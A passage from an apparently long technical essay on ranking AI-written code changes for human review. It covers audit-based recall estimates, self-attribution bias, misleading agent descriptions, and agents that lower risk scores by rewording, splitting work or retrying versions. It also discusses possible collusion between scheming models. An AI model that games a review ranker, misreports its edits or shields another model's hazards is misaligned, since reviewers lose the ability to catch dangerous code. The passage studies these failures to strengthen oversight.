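A thousand changes have too many possible outcomes to list, but a computer can simulate them. It randomly marks each change as hazardous or safe according to its probability, calculates recall, and repeats this a few thousand times. The average is the expected recall, and the spread shows how much recall might vary. The same method works for average precision and normalized gain, which also have uncertain denominators. If there are many independent changes with small probabilities, the shortcut gives almost the same answer as the simulation. The shortcut is less reliable when one faulty prompt could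 make 40 changes hazardous at once, and the simulation must then mark those changes as a group rather than independently.

### Grading a ranker with its own probabilities

All these calculations take the probabilities as given. If the ranker being tested supplied them, the result is very weak evidence of the ranker's quality. By the probability ranking principle, no other order can score higher on those probabilities than the ranker's own, however bad its estimates are. For example, if a ranker gave each of its first 100 changes a 20% risk and all the others zero, the calculated recall for those 100 would be 100%.

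Oosterhuis and colleagues' data show how large this effect can be. They had a language model, Flan-UL2, rate how relevant documents were to search queries, and then scored several orders of the same documents with both human labels and the model's labels. The measure was discounted gain over the first ten places:

| Order | TREC-DL, human labels | TREC-DL, model labels | Robust04, human labels | Robust04, model labels |
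|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (a standard keyword method) | 8.25 | 12.93 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| The model's own order | 12.81 | 23.73 | 3.23 | 7.17 |
| Perfect order by human labels | 19.00 | 17.44 | 5.70 | 4.65 |

The model's own order scored well above the perfect order on both collections when the model's labels were used for scoring. Its order was better than BM25's, but its labels overstated the difference. On Robust04, its advantage over BM25 was 19% by human labels and 66% by its own.

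If a different model supplies the hazard probabilities, the ranker is no longer guaranteed the best score, but both models can still miss the same hazards. Some of the labels therefore have to come from people reviewing changes that were selected without using a model.

### What a random audit can show

An audit sample supplies those labels. Experts review each selected change in full, and because the team knows every change's chance of selection, each audited hazard can stand for several others:

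estimated missed hazards = sum over audited hazards of (1 ÷ chance of selection)

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Averaged over many possible draws, the estimate equals the true number no matter how good the ranker is, as long as every unread change has some chance of selection. Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz, in *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*, proposed a similar use of sampling to test search systems.

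Suppose experts audit 90 of the 900 changes left unread in one week and find 1 hazard. Each unread change had a one-in-ten chance of being audited, so the estimate is 10 missed hazards. Reviewers found 12 hazards, so estimated recall is 12 ÷ 22, or about 55%.

One hazard is very little evidence, though. The exact 95% confidence interval for a rate of 1 in 90 extends up to about 6%, or 54 of the 900 changes. The minimum is the 1 hazard that the experts found. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 18% (12 ÷ 66) to 92% (12 ÷ 13).

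An audit can find no hazards even when some exist. If 8 of the 900 unread changes are hazardous, as in the running example, a one-in-ten audit has about a 43% chance of missing all 8, and the estimate of recall will then be 100%. As a rule of thumb, when an audit of n changes finds no hazards, the true hazard rate among the unread changes could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For an audit of 90 changes, that is 3.3%, or 30 missed hazards among the 900, which would mean a recall of only 29%.

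Pooling audits from several weeks narrows the interval for recall. If ten such audits cover 900 of 9,000 unread changes and find 8 hazards, an estimated 80 hazards were missed, compared with 120 found. Recall is again estimated at 60%, with an interval from about 43% to 78%.

But auditing 90 changes a week nearly doubles the reading for a team that can review 100. If the team used only 10 of its 100 weekly reviews for audits, it would find about 5 hazards a year through them. That is enough to notice a ranker that misses most hazards, but not to tell a recall of 55% from one of 65%.

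The estimate also assumes that reviewers recognised all 12 hazards in the first 100 places. If they noticed only half, they would record 6, and estimated recall would fall to 38% (6 ÷ 16) even though the ranking was just as good. The audit should therefore include some changes that people have already reviewed, and the experts should read both groups equally carefully.

### Average precision from a sample

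A random sample can also be used to estimate average precision. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, start by describing average precision as the average score of a repeated random trial. Each trial picks a random hazard, then a random place from the top of the list down to that hazard, and scores 1 if the change there is hazardous or 0 if it isn't.

To play this game with a sample, we need the expected score for each known hazard. If the hazard is in place k, there is a 1-in-k chance of picking the hazard itself, which scores 1. Otherwise, the pick is one of the k − 1 changes above it, and the best guess for the score is the share of audited changes there that turned out to be hazardous:

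expected precision at place k = 1 ÷ k + ((k − 1) ÷ k) × share of audited changes above k that are hazardous

Suppose the experts find a hazard in place 40, and 3 of the 13 changes they audited above it are also hazardous. The estimated precision at place 40 is 1/40 + (39/40) × (3/13), or 0.25. Inferred average precision is the mean of these estimates over all the known hazards. In the original version, designed for search, Yilmaz and Aslam also count documents outside the judging pool as irrelevant, and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when no higher-ranked document has been judged.

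One test of inferred average precision used random samples of the judgments from a search competition. With 10% of the judgments, it typically differed from the true value by 0.027, compared with 0.148 for bpref. With 5%, the errors were 0.046 and 0.197. The two measures differed much less in how well they ordered the search systems, and both had a Kendall's tau of 0.88 at 10%. Inferred average precision is therefore more useful to a team that wants the value itself than to one that only wants to know which ranker is better.

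The formula assumes that every change had the same chance of being examined. A team that reads its first 100 changes in full and audits a tenth of the rest has to weight the readings in the formula, which later versions of the measure allow.

### Auditing some changes more heavily

An audit learns most where hazards are likely, so it helps to sample more heavily there and adjust the weights. The ten-week calibration example gives the average number of hazards in each part of the weekly list. The 90 audits could be divided like this:

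| Places in the list | Changes | Hazards | Changes audited | Weight of each audited hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101–300 | 200 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| 301–600 | 300 | 2.8 | 40 | 7.5 |
| 601–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 10 | 40 |

The standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is about 6.7 hazards with this design, compared with about 8.5 for an even one-in-ten audit, so the interval is about a fifth narrower. An even audit would need to cover about 130 changes to do as well.

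An unexpected hazard near the bottom of the list distorts the estimate more, because it adds 40 to the total. Leaving those changes out of the audit to avoid this would be a mistake. In the earlier example of selective labels, an audit that followed the retrained ranker's scores too closely would have left the changes to deployment settings unread.

Sampling by severity can make a much bigger difference. In the previous section, Ranker C missed one hazard of severity 1,000, three of severity 100 and four of severity 20, a total of 1,380. An even audit of 90 changes estimates this total with a standard error of about 3,050, which makes the estimate nearly useless. The error is so large because the audit has a 90% chance of missing the worst hazard and, if it does sample that hazard, counts it ten times.

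Suppose instead that only 60 of the 900 unread changes touch code where a mistake could do 1,000 units of harm. If experts audit 45 of those and 45 of the other 840, the standard error falls to about 940. That is still large, but the experts now have a 75% chance of reading the worst missed hazard, up from 10%. The experts can identify the 60 changes by the code each one touches, so this design doesn't depend on the ranker's scores.

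### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

A language model can label all 900 unread changes for much less than it costs to have experts read 90. Its labels will contain errors, but the audit can measure those errors and correct for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023, and Oosterhuis and colleagues applied it to search rankings:

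estimated hazard rate = average model label over all unread changes + average of (expert label − model label) over audited changes

The first part uses the model's many labels, and the second removes their average error. If the model labels twice as many changes hazardous as it should, the second part subtracts the excess. As long as the audited changes are a random sample, an inaccurate model doesn't bias the estimate and only widens the interval.

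Suppose the team pools ten weeks, and the model labels 120 of the 9,000 unread changes as hazardous. Experts audit 900 of the unread changes at random, including 12 that the model labelled hazardous. They confirm 7 of the 12, reject 5, and find 1 hazard that the model missed. The average correction per change is (1 − 5) ÷ 900. Over 9,000 changes, this lowers the estimate by 40, from 120 to 80 hazards among the unread changes.

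The audit alone would also give an estimate of 80, from its 8 hazards. Using the model improves precision only a little, reducing the standard error from about 27 hazards to 23. If the model had raised 20 false alarms among the audited changes instead of 5, the standard error would have risen to about 43, and the team would have done better to use the audit alone.

The audit's uncertainty depends on the number of hazards, while the corrected estimate's uncertainty depends on the number of mistakes the model makes. When hazards are rare, the model's yes-or-no labels therefore help only if more than half the changes it flags are hazardous. Most of the risk models described earlier had much lower precision than that.

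Probabilities are safer than yes-or-no labels, because a model whose "hazardous" labels are right a third of the time can output 33% instead. If a model gives only yes-or-no labels, the team can get much the same effect by multiplying them by the model's precision in earlier audits. Oosterhuis and colleagues likewise found that smoothing their model's label probabilities seemed to improve the intervals.

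The experiments measured how many search queries needed full human labels before 95% intervals contained the true score at least 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference needed fewer than 20 queries on TREC-DL and fewer than 40 on Robust04. The usual method, which repeatedly resamples the human labels alone, needed at least 40 on TREC-DL and still fell slightly short with 100 on Robust04. The main benefit of prediction-powered inference was that its intervals became reliable with fewer labeled queries. They were no narrower than the usual method's intervals on Robust04, and they were wider on TREC-DL.

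Oosterhuis and colleagues also distorted the model's labels, up to reversing them completely. With over 100 labelled queries, the intervals still contained the true score at least 95% of the time, but they became wider than those from human labels alone. When they made the labels more accurate, the intervals became narrower than the usual ones. They used Flan-UL2 because it was open and acknowledged that stronger models existed, so a current model might well do better.

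These results are hard to apply directly to code review for two reasons. Each data point in the experiments was a query with its own ranked list, but a review team produces only one such list a week, so collecting 20 data points would mean labelling every change for 20 weeks. Applying the method to individual changes, as in the example above, avoids this. The standard interval also assumes that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, which is unreasonable when an audit contains only a few disagreements. If the experts agreed with the model on all 90 changes in a weekly audit, the correction would seem to have no uncertainty. The three-in-n rule is better here because it accounts for the possibility that the model is still wrong about 3% of the time.

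### Comparing two rankers on the same changes

Finding out which of two rankers is better takes much less reading than measuring the recall of either. In the example at the start of this section, the old and new rankers share 60 of their first 100 places. Those 60 changes can't favour either ranker, and neither can the 860 that both leave out. Only the 40 changes that each ranker picks alone make any difference, so experts need to read just 80 changes:

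difference in recall = (hazards only the new ranker picks − hazards only the old ranker picks) ÷ all hazards

Reviewers found 7 hazards in the new ranker's 40 changes and 4 in the old ranker's. Nobody knows the total number of hazards, but it is the same for both rankers, so the new one did better that week.

Experts should read both sets from scratch, without knowing which ranker picked which change. If the team relied on ordinary reviews for the old ranker's picks, and those reviews had caught only half the hazards, the old ranker's count would be 2 instead of 4, against 7 for the new ranker. If 80 changes are too many, the experts can read a random half of each set and double the counts.

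A result of 7 to 4 could easily be luck, since two equally good rankers would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Ten weeks at the same rate would give 70 to 40, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes the hazards are independent. Near-identical changes from one faulty prompt are not independent and could decide the comparison on their own, so they should count as a single hazard.

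Weighting the hazards by severity could reverse the result, as it did for Rankers C and D, but both comparisons use the same 80 readings.

The size of the improvement depends on the total number of hazards. Reviewers found 12 hazards with the old ranker and the comparison revealed another 7, so there were at least 19. The one-week audit was consistent with as many as 66. The new ranker's 3 extra hazards therefore raise that week's recall by 5 to 16 percentage points.

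## How the generating model can bias the order

The generating model can affect how a ranker scores its changes. A coding agent can write a change's description, test plan and comments as well as its code, and many rankers read this text too. The risk model that Abreu and colleagues tested at Meta, for instance, reads a change's title and test plan along with its code.

The generator can affect its changes' place in the queue in other ways. Some coding tools ask it to rate the change it has just written. The ranker may be the same model or a closely related one. The generator often decides whether a task becomes one large change or several small ones. A company may also train or choose generators based on how many of their changes people accept. All of these can bias the order even if the generator isn't trying to avoid review.

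### When a bias changes the order

A bias that lowers every probability by the same proportion does not change the review order. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found something close to this in AI judges of code, which scored programs too low but ranked them fairly accurately. Such a bias still matters if a fixed cut-off decides which changes skip review, because more changes will fall below it. It also matters if the queue includes human-written changes whose probabilities are not lowered by the same proportion.

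Subtracting the same amount from every probability can change the order. In the five-change example, subtracting 1.9 percentage points from each would cut the expected harm of C, the dosage formula, from 20 to 1 and move it from first place to third.

A bias that affects only some changes can do more damage. Suppose the ranker underestimates only C's probability, perhaps because C's description is reassuring. The reviewer again has an hour, works in order of expected harm and skips any change that doesn't fit in the time left.

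| Estimated probability for C | Order by expected harm | Changes read | True expected harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (correct) | C, B, E, D, A | C, B | 25 |
| 0.004 | B, C, E, D, A | B, C | 25 |
| 0.0019 | B, E, C, D, A | B, E, A | 7.3 |
| 0.0002 | B, E, D, A, C | B, E, A | 7.3 |

An estimate of 0.0002 moves C from first to last. But an estimate a little more than ten times too low is enough to leave C unread, because the reviewer would read B and E first and have only 10 minutes left for C, which takes 20.

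### Models that rate their own patches

The simplest way to get a risk score is to ask the agent that wrote a change how risky it is. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of self-rating with ten language models. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers then ran each project's tests to see which patches worked.

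The model rated the patch in three settings. In the baseline, it saw the patch in a new conversation, as something a user had sent. In the second, it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In the third, it wrote the patch first, then rated it in answer to a follow-up question.

| How the model rated its patch | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 |
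| Same response | 0.89 |

These figures appear to come from one model rather than an average of ten, and the paper identifies it as GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. At 0.89, the model puts 11% of pairs of passing and failing patches in the wrong order, compared with 1% at baseline. If self-ratings separated hazardous from harmless changes equally well, about 108 of the 980 harmless changes in the running example would rank above the average hazard, compared with 10 at baseline, which is a large difference when there is time to review 100 changes.

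The ratings rose mostly for failing patches, which are the ones a ranker most needs to flag. In one setting of a separate experiment, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when they judged it as their own work. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed models an insecure patch in a new conversation and said either that the model itself had written it or that another model had. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The large shifts occurred when the model had just written the patch in the same conversation.

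The bias was also much weaker when another model wrote the patch but the conversation made it look like the rater's own, and the area under the curve stayed at 0.99. A team that tests its self-rating agent on stored patches could therefore find no problem and still get poor ratings in daily use.

The experiments used short, simple tasks, and the researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve. The bias could be larger or smaller in an agent's long working session. A code change can also pass a project's tests and still be unsafe.

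A self-rating can also influence a separate ranker that reads it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code and told them that an automated analysis had marked it either safe or vulnerable. The C and C++ test set had 435 vulnerable snippets and 435 harmless counterparts. When told the code was vulnerable rather than safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities, but its false alarm rate rose by 32 points. GPT 5.2 caught 9 points fewer of the vulnerabilities. The researchers didn't attribute the verdict to the code's author, so a generator's own rating might have a different effect.

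### When the ranker is a related model

A separate ranker avoids self-rating but may still favour code from its own model family. This concern goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and that models better at recognising their own news summaries tended to favour them more.

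This kind of self-preference is hard to distinguish from good judgment, because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgment of quality from the score a model gives its own work. For code, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares how many programs a judge approves with how many pass their tests. If five of ten programs pass and the judge approves five, its measured bias is zero, even if the five it approved all failed.

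In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out another problem with the usual measurements. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be unsure which answer is right when it judges, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. They compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of being the better choice and other models' wrong answers about 29%, so only the remaining 6.5 points could be self-preference.

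According to the paper's introduction, uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, but the abstract uses that number for a different quantity. In the results, much of the apparent self-preference still disappears under this control, though some remains in several models.

A model's limited understanding is a reason not to use it for both writing and ranking code changes. If it misunderstands how a payment service handles refunds, a copy of it may misjudge the resulting code's risk, even if it doesn't favor its own work. A different model might understand refunds correctly, although it could make the same mistake.

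More recent models may show little self-preference when they don't know who produced something. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences and rated one another's choices. The models wrote no text, so they couldn't recognise one another's style. The researchers found no overall self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

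But calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of who had actually made it. This effect is not much larger than the weak effect of naming the author in the patch experiments. The label moved ratings by 5% to 10% of the scale's range in the story task and typically by no more than 5% in the code task. Labels may also sway a judge more when it rates a matter of taste.

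*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI review tools often review code from the same provider, so related models already review one another's code. In the paper's data, projects merged 45% of the agent-written changes that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. These rates don't show whether the tools were lenient, because the tools only commented on changes and never approved them.

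### Comments and labels that sway AI judges of code

A ranker from an unrelated model family still reads what the generator wrote, so surface features of that text could bias the order. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features affect AI judges of code. They took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one right and one wrong solution to each, and altered the solutions without changing their behaviour. They then asked six models whether each solution was correct.

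A comment claiming that the code was correct had the most consistent effect in the code's favour. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 83% of the correct Python solutions, up from 64%, but also 35% of the incorrect ones, up from 19%. Such comments might not alter the order much if every change carried one, but if only one generator habitually wrote them, its changes would move down the review queue whether or not they were safe.

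Giving variables long, random names also tended to make judges more favourable, so removing comments wouldn't solve the whole problem. Having the judge write test cases before deciding reduced the bias somewhat. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the comment's effect on wrong Python solutions fell from 11.7 percentage points to 6.7, but accuracy on unaltered code also fell, from about 72% to 67%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be less affected.

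Shahriar and colleagues tested more recent models and found that statements about who wrote the code still affected some of them. On average, the five open models' vulnerability detection rate was 18 percentage points higher when the prompt attributed the code to a newly hired junior developer instead of a senior security engineer. The effect was small or reversed in GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. False alarms generally rose and fell with detections, so the labels changed how readily models flagged code without making them better at telling safe code from dangerous code.

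The label changed detection by an average of 17 points for vulnerabilities that require reasoning about the program, such as keeping track of its state, and by 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern. A reassuring label could therefore push the subtler vulnerabilities further down the queue.

A small average effect can also hide a change in the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the prompt named the senior engineer and 15 others only when it named the junior developer. These nearly cancelled out in its average, even though the label changed the verdict on 27 vulnerable snippets.

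AI judges can be too harsh as well as too lenient. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect, criticising code that meets its requirements. If some generators' styles attract more of this criticism than others, reviewers will spend time on harmless changes from those generators and have less time for hazards elsewhere.

### What agents write about their changes

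Descriptions can mislead a ranker only if they differ from the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 agent-written changes on GitHub. They used an automated measure of whether each description suited the amount of code changed, the types of file edited and the kind of task. By this measure, 1.7% of the changes had a clear mismatch, which would be 17 a week in the running example.

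The rate varied from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, so the potential bias differs between generators. But many of Copilot's mismatches may have been abandoned drafts, since projects merged only 8 of its 234 mismatched changes. The measure caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a sample that two researchers labelled by hand. It would probably miss a description that names the right files but doesn't mention one dangerous line.

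The researchers also sorted 432 partly or clearly mismatched descriptions by type of mismatch. In 45%, the agent claimed to have made an edit that wasn't in the code. Another 22% left out significant edits. Both types could matter for safety, because a ranker might rate a change as safer because of a permission check that doesn't exist, or miss an edit the description leaves out.

Projects accepted 28% of the clearly mismatched changes, compared with 80% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for size, task and agent. This suggests that people often notice a bad description or the poor work behind it, though projects still merged 115 of the mismatched changes. It doesn't show that an automated ranker would notice these problems.

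Even accurate descriptions vary in style. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 changes by five agents. OpenAI Codex used more headings and lists than the others, and projects merged 82.6% of its changes, compared with 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. Across the agents, reviewers responded faster when descriptions were more structured.

Codex's changes were smaller, and their median time from opening to closing was 0.02 hours, or about a minute. In many cases, the person who requested the change had probably decided to merge it before any reviewer could read the description. Codex's success therefore should not be credited to the headings, and Watanabe and colleagues make no causal claim.

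Often no other person reads the description. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) used the same collection of changes and found no recorded human review for 84% of them. AI agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the changes that had any recorded review. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, but other models are clearly among the main readers of an agent's description.

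People decide which AI-written changes to review partly based on information that an agent can supply. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents were more willing to review a change if it had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for it. An agent can easily produce a polished explanation and a set of tests, but a named person who answers questions about the code is harder to imitate. A ranker could therefore reasonably give more weight to whether a change has such a person.

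### How the generator divides the work

Agents also differ in how much they put into each change, which can affect the order when a ranker scores changes separately. Suppose a task has a 2% risk and the cut-off for human review is 0.4%, the break-even probability in the earlier example. If the agent submits the task as one change, it goes to a reviewer. If the agent splits it into six equally risky changes, each has a risk of about 0.33%, so all six can land without review even though the total risk is still about 2%.

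Combining work can also hide a hazard if the team orders changes by expected harm per minute. On its own, C has an expected harm of 20 and takes 20 minutes to read, so it ranks first at 1 unit per minute. If the agent adds harmless reformatting that takes another 180 minutes to read, C falls to 0.1 units per minute and ranks behind both B and E.

Either outcome can occur without intent, since smaller changes are often good practice and agents may tidy nearby files out of habit. Scoring all the changes from one task together prevents the splitting problem, but may give reviewers a bundle that is hard to read in one sitting. For combined work, the team can use a program to separate pure reformatting from the rest before estimating reading time.

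### Selecting generators by acceptance

A company can itself introduce bias by choosing generators by how well their changes do in review. Suppose it tries two versions of an agent for a week each, and each version produces 20 hazardous changes. Reviewers find 12 of Version X's hazards but only 6 of Version Y's, because Version Y writes more reassuring descriptions and its hazards rank lower. The company would probably choose Version Y, although 14 of its hazards went unread, compared with 8 of Version X's.

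If the company repeats this with every new version, it will tend to keep the generators whose hazards its ranker misses. Training an agent directly on acceptance could have the same effect faster. This is a prediction from how selection works, and no study described here trained a coding agent against a risk ranker and measured how dangerous the agent's changes were.

The evidence for deliberate strategy is weaker still. Researchers have suggested that scheming models might collude, for example when one copy of a model doesn't report another copy's harmful action. Khullar and colleagues found a similar outcome in models they consider very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that ruling out scheming doesn't rule out failures that look like collusion, and that such a failure may not be decisive evidence of scheming.

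A team could look for strategic behaviour by giving a generator the same tasks twice, telling it in only one run that low-scoring changes skip human review. If the scores are lower in that run but experts find the code just as dangerous, the generator is adapting to the ranker. This wouldn't prove that it has a plan, because training on acceptance might have taught it to respond that way.

How far a team can trust its tests depends on whether the bias is unintended or strategic. An unintended bias should appear in any test that resembles normal work. A strategic generator might behave differently if it could recognise the test, so the audit needs to include changes from the live queue that nobody marked in advance.

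### Whether a lower score means a safer change

If an agent can see its risk score, it can keep reworking a change until the score drops. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) studied a similar problem in *Strategic Classification*, where people alter their applications to get a better decision. They model it as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting candidates, and each candidate then makes the alteration with the highest payoff:

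payoff = value of the resulting decision − cost of the alteration

Whoever sets the review rule wants decisions to reflect each code change as it was before an agent altered it to lower its score. In simple cases, this means setting a stricter cut-off. Suppose changes with a risk score below 0.4% skip review, and agents can easily take up to 0.3 percentage points off any score without making the code safer. Changes that started at almost 0.7% can then skip review. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1% corrects this, because only changes that started below 0.4% can get under it. But a change that scores 0.3% without any such alteration now needs either a review or pointless reworking.

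The model assumes that alterations never improve the candidate. Code is different because reworking a change can remove the hazard:

| What the agent does | Risk score | Actual danger |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing limit on the dose | Probably falls | Falls |
| Removes an unnecessary edit to user permissions | Falls | Falls |
| Adds a test that would fail if the dose were wrong | Falls | Falls only if a failed test stops the change from landing |
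| Rewrites the description | May fall | Stays the same |
| Divides the change into pieces | Falls for each piece | Stays about the same in total |

A lower score is therefore good evidence that a change is safer only if the agent altered something that causes harm. In Meta's trial of an extra reviewer, more final versions scored below the high-risk threshold, but the trial didn't measure whether they were safer.

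A low score is less reliable when an agent can try several versions of a change and submit the one that scores lowest. In the running example, a hazardous change has a 60% chance of ranking in the first 100, high enough for review. Suppose the agent tries five equally dangerous versions. The one it submits will be reviewed only if all five would rank that high, and if the ranker's errors were independent, the chance of that would be about 8% (0.6⁵). Similar versions usually get similar scores, so the real chance of catching the hazard is higher, but the lowest of five scores is still likely to be too low.

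Experts can test whether reworking helps by grading the first and final versions of a random sample of changes without knowing which is which. An easier check is to score both versions with a second ranker whose scores the agent has never seen. If only the original ranker's score falls, the agent has probably exploited a quirk of that ranker. If both scores fall, the change may be safer, though the rankers could share a weakness.

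The team could hide the scores from the agent, but then the agent loses feedback that might help it fix real faults. The team could also rank each change by the highest score any of its versions received. This removes the reward for repeated attempts, but reviewers will spend time on hazards the agent has already fixed.

### Testing for generator bias

The most direct way to test how the generating model's text affects the order is to score every change twice, with and without its description, test plan and comments, and count how many changes cross the cut-off for human review. A ranker trained on descriptions may give unreliable scores without them, so a fair test needs a version of the ranker trained on code alone for the second score.

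Suppose 30 of the first 100 changes drop out when the ranker sees only code, and 30 others take their places. The text has altered nearly a third of what people read, and experts have to read those 60 changes to find out whether it made the order better or worse. If they find 4 hazards among the changes the text had kept out of the first 100, and 1 among those it had brought in, reviewers saw 3 fewer hazards that week because of the text. But if the two orders were equally good, a split of 4 to 1 or more uneven would still occur more than a third of the time, so the team would need to repeat the test over several weeks.

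A team can measure the effect of wording by keeping the code fixed, as the experiments on AI judges did. The team has each of its generators describe the same 200 past changes, then scores each change with each description. Any consistent difference between the generators' scores must come from the descriptions, because the code is identical. This needs only computing time and no expert reading, but it can't show which description led to the most accurate score.

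Neither test detects bias in how the ranker reads a generator's code. To check for this bias, the team can compare the hazard rates that random audits find below the cut-off for each generator. Suppose Generators X and Y each wrote 450 of the 900 unread changes, with 2 hazards among X's and 6 among Y's. Auditing a tenth of the unread changes for ten weeks would find about 2 hazards from X and 6 from Y. If the two rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time.

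After 30 weeks, the audits would find about 6 and 18, and the chance of such a split would be about 2%. By then, experts would have read 2,700 changes, which would cost $270,000 at $100 per reading. The company may well have replaced both generators before the result is clear.

These rates can differ without bias, because more of Y's changes might lie just below the cut-off, where hazards are more common. The team should therefore compare changes with similar scores. If Y's are still hazardous three times as often as X's, the ranker is underestimating Y's risk relative to X's, and the team can raise Y's scores to match the audit results.

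### Remedies and their costs

The best-supported remedy is to have the ranker read each change in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced it. This avoids most of the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. The main drawback is extra computation, because the model has to process the code again instead of reusing its earlier work on the conversation. The ranker also loses the developer's instructions, which might have helped it notice an edit that nobody requested, but a program can pass on the original request without the agent's replies.

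Using a different model for ranking reduces the risk that the ranker will overlook the same hazards as the generator. But the team may have to pay another provider and send it private code, and a weaker ranker could miss more hazards than its independence helps catch. The team should compare the two models on its own audited changes before switching.

Leaving the generating model's name out of the text that the language model reads takes almost no effort and removes the effect of labels. But the generating model's record on similar tasks is useful evidence of risk, so the team can add it afterwards as a number in the final risk calculation.

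Removing all generator-written text has a bigger drawback, because an accurate description helps a ranker understand the code. Meta's ARCTIC system compromises by withholding the description only from the model that summarises the code for its drift check. A false description therefore can't influence the summary, although comments in the code still could. The system needs several model calls for each change.

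A team that can score each change twice, once with its description and once without, could rank by the higher score, so that a reassuring description can never move a change down. But if reviewers can read only the first 100 changes, every change this brings into the first 100 pushes another out. If a description correctly explains why some alarming code is safe, reviewers would still spend time on that code and might miss a real hazard in 101st place.

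## How reviewers respond to a ranked list

A ranker can put a hazardous change in front of a reviewer, but the reviewer still has to recognise the hazard. In the running example, 12 of the 20 weekly hazards reach reviewers. If their catch rate, the share of hazards they recognise among the changes they read, is 70%, they stop 8.4 hazards a week on average. At 40%, they stop 4.8, and the other 7.2 are merged with their approval.

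### Better ranking or better reading

The table shows how many hazards reviewers stop each week with different rankers. The better ranker is the one from the earlier comparison that puts 15 hazards in the first 100 places.

| Order of the changes | Hazards that reach reviewers | Stopped at a 40% catch rate | Stopped at a 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Current ranker | 12 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
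| Better ranker | 15 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Perfect ranker | 20 | 8.0 | 14.0 |

With the current ranker, raising reviewers' catch rate from 40% to 70% stops 3.6 more hazards a week. Switching to the better ranker while the catch rate stays at 40% stops only 1.2 more. Even with a perfect ranker, reviewers who catch 40% would stop slightly fewer hazards than reviewers who catch 70% with the current one. But if a team picks changes at random, the same increase in catch rate stops only 0.6 more hazards a week, so that team should probably get a ranker first.

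Careful reading also takes time. Suppose reviewers have to spend twice as long on each change to raise their catch rate from 40% to 70%, so they read only 50 changes a week. If the first 50 places hold 9 hazards, as in the earlier example, they stop 6.3, more than the 4.8 they stop at the faster pace. With a random order, they would stop 0.7 instead of 0.8, so slower reading helps only if the ranking is good.

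### How many faults people find

In several experiments, reviewers missed about half of the faults researchers had planted. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 people a change of five short Java files with two planted faults. About half of them found each fault, and 30 found neither. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs. The median review without AI help caught 50% of the planted problems.

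Reviewers find some faults much more often than others. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested 85 developers on two code changes. Among those who saw no earlier reviewer's comment, the share who found a given fault ranged from 12% to 82%.

A team's own catch rate may not be 50%, partly because researchers try to avoid faults that everyone or no one would find. Spadini and colleagues ran pilots partly to check this. The code was also new to the participants, and an engineer who works on a payment system every day may notice more. But a team may catch less, because real queues include many quick approvals, and Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review.

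### Faults in the first file and the last

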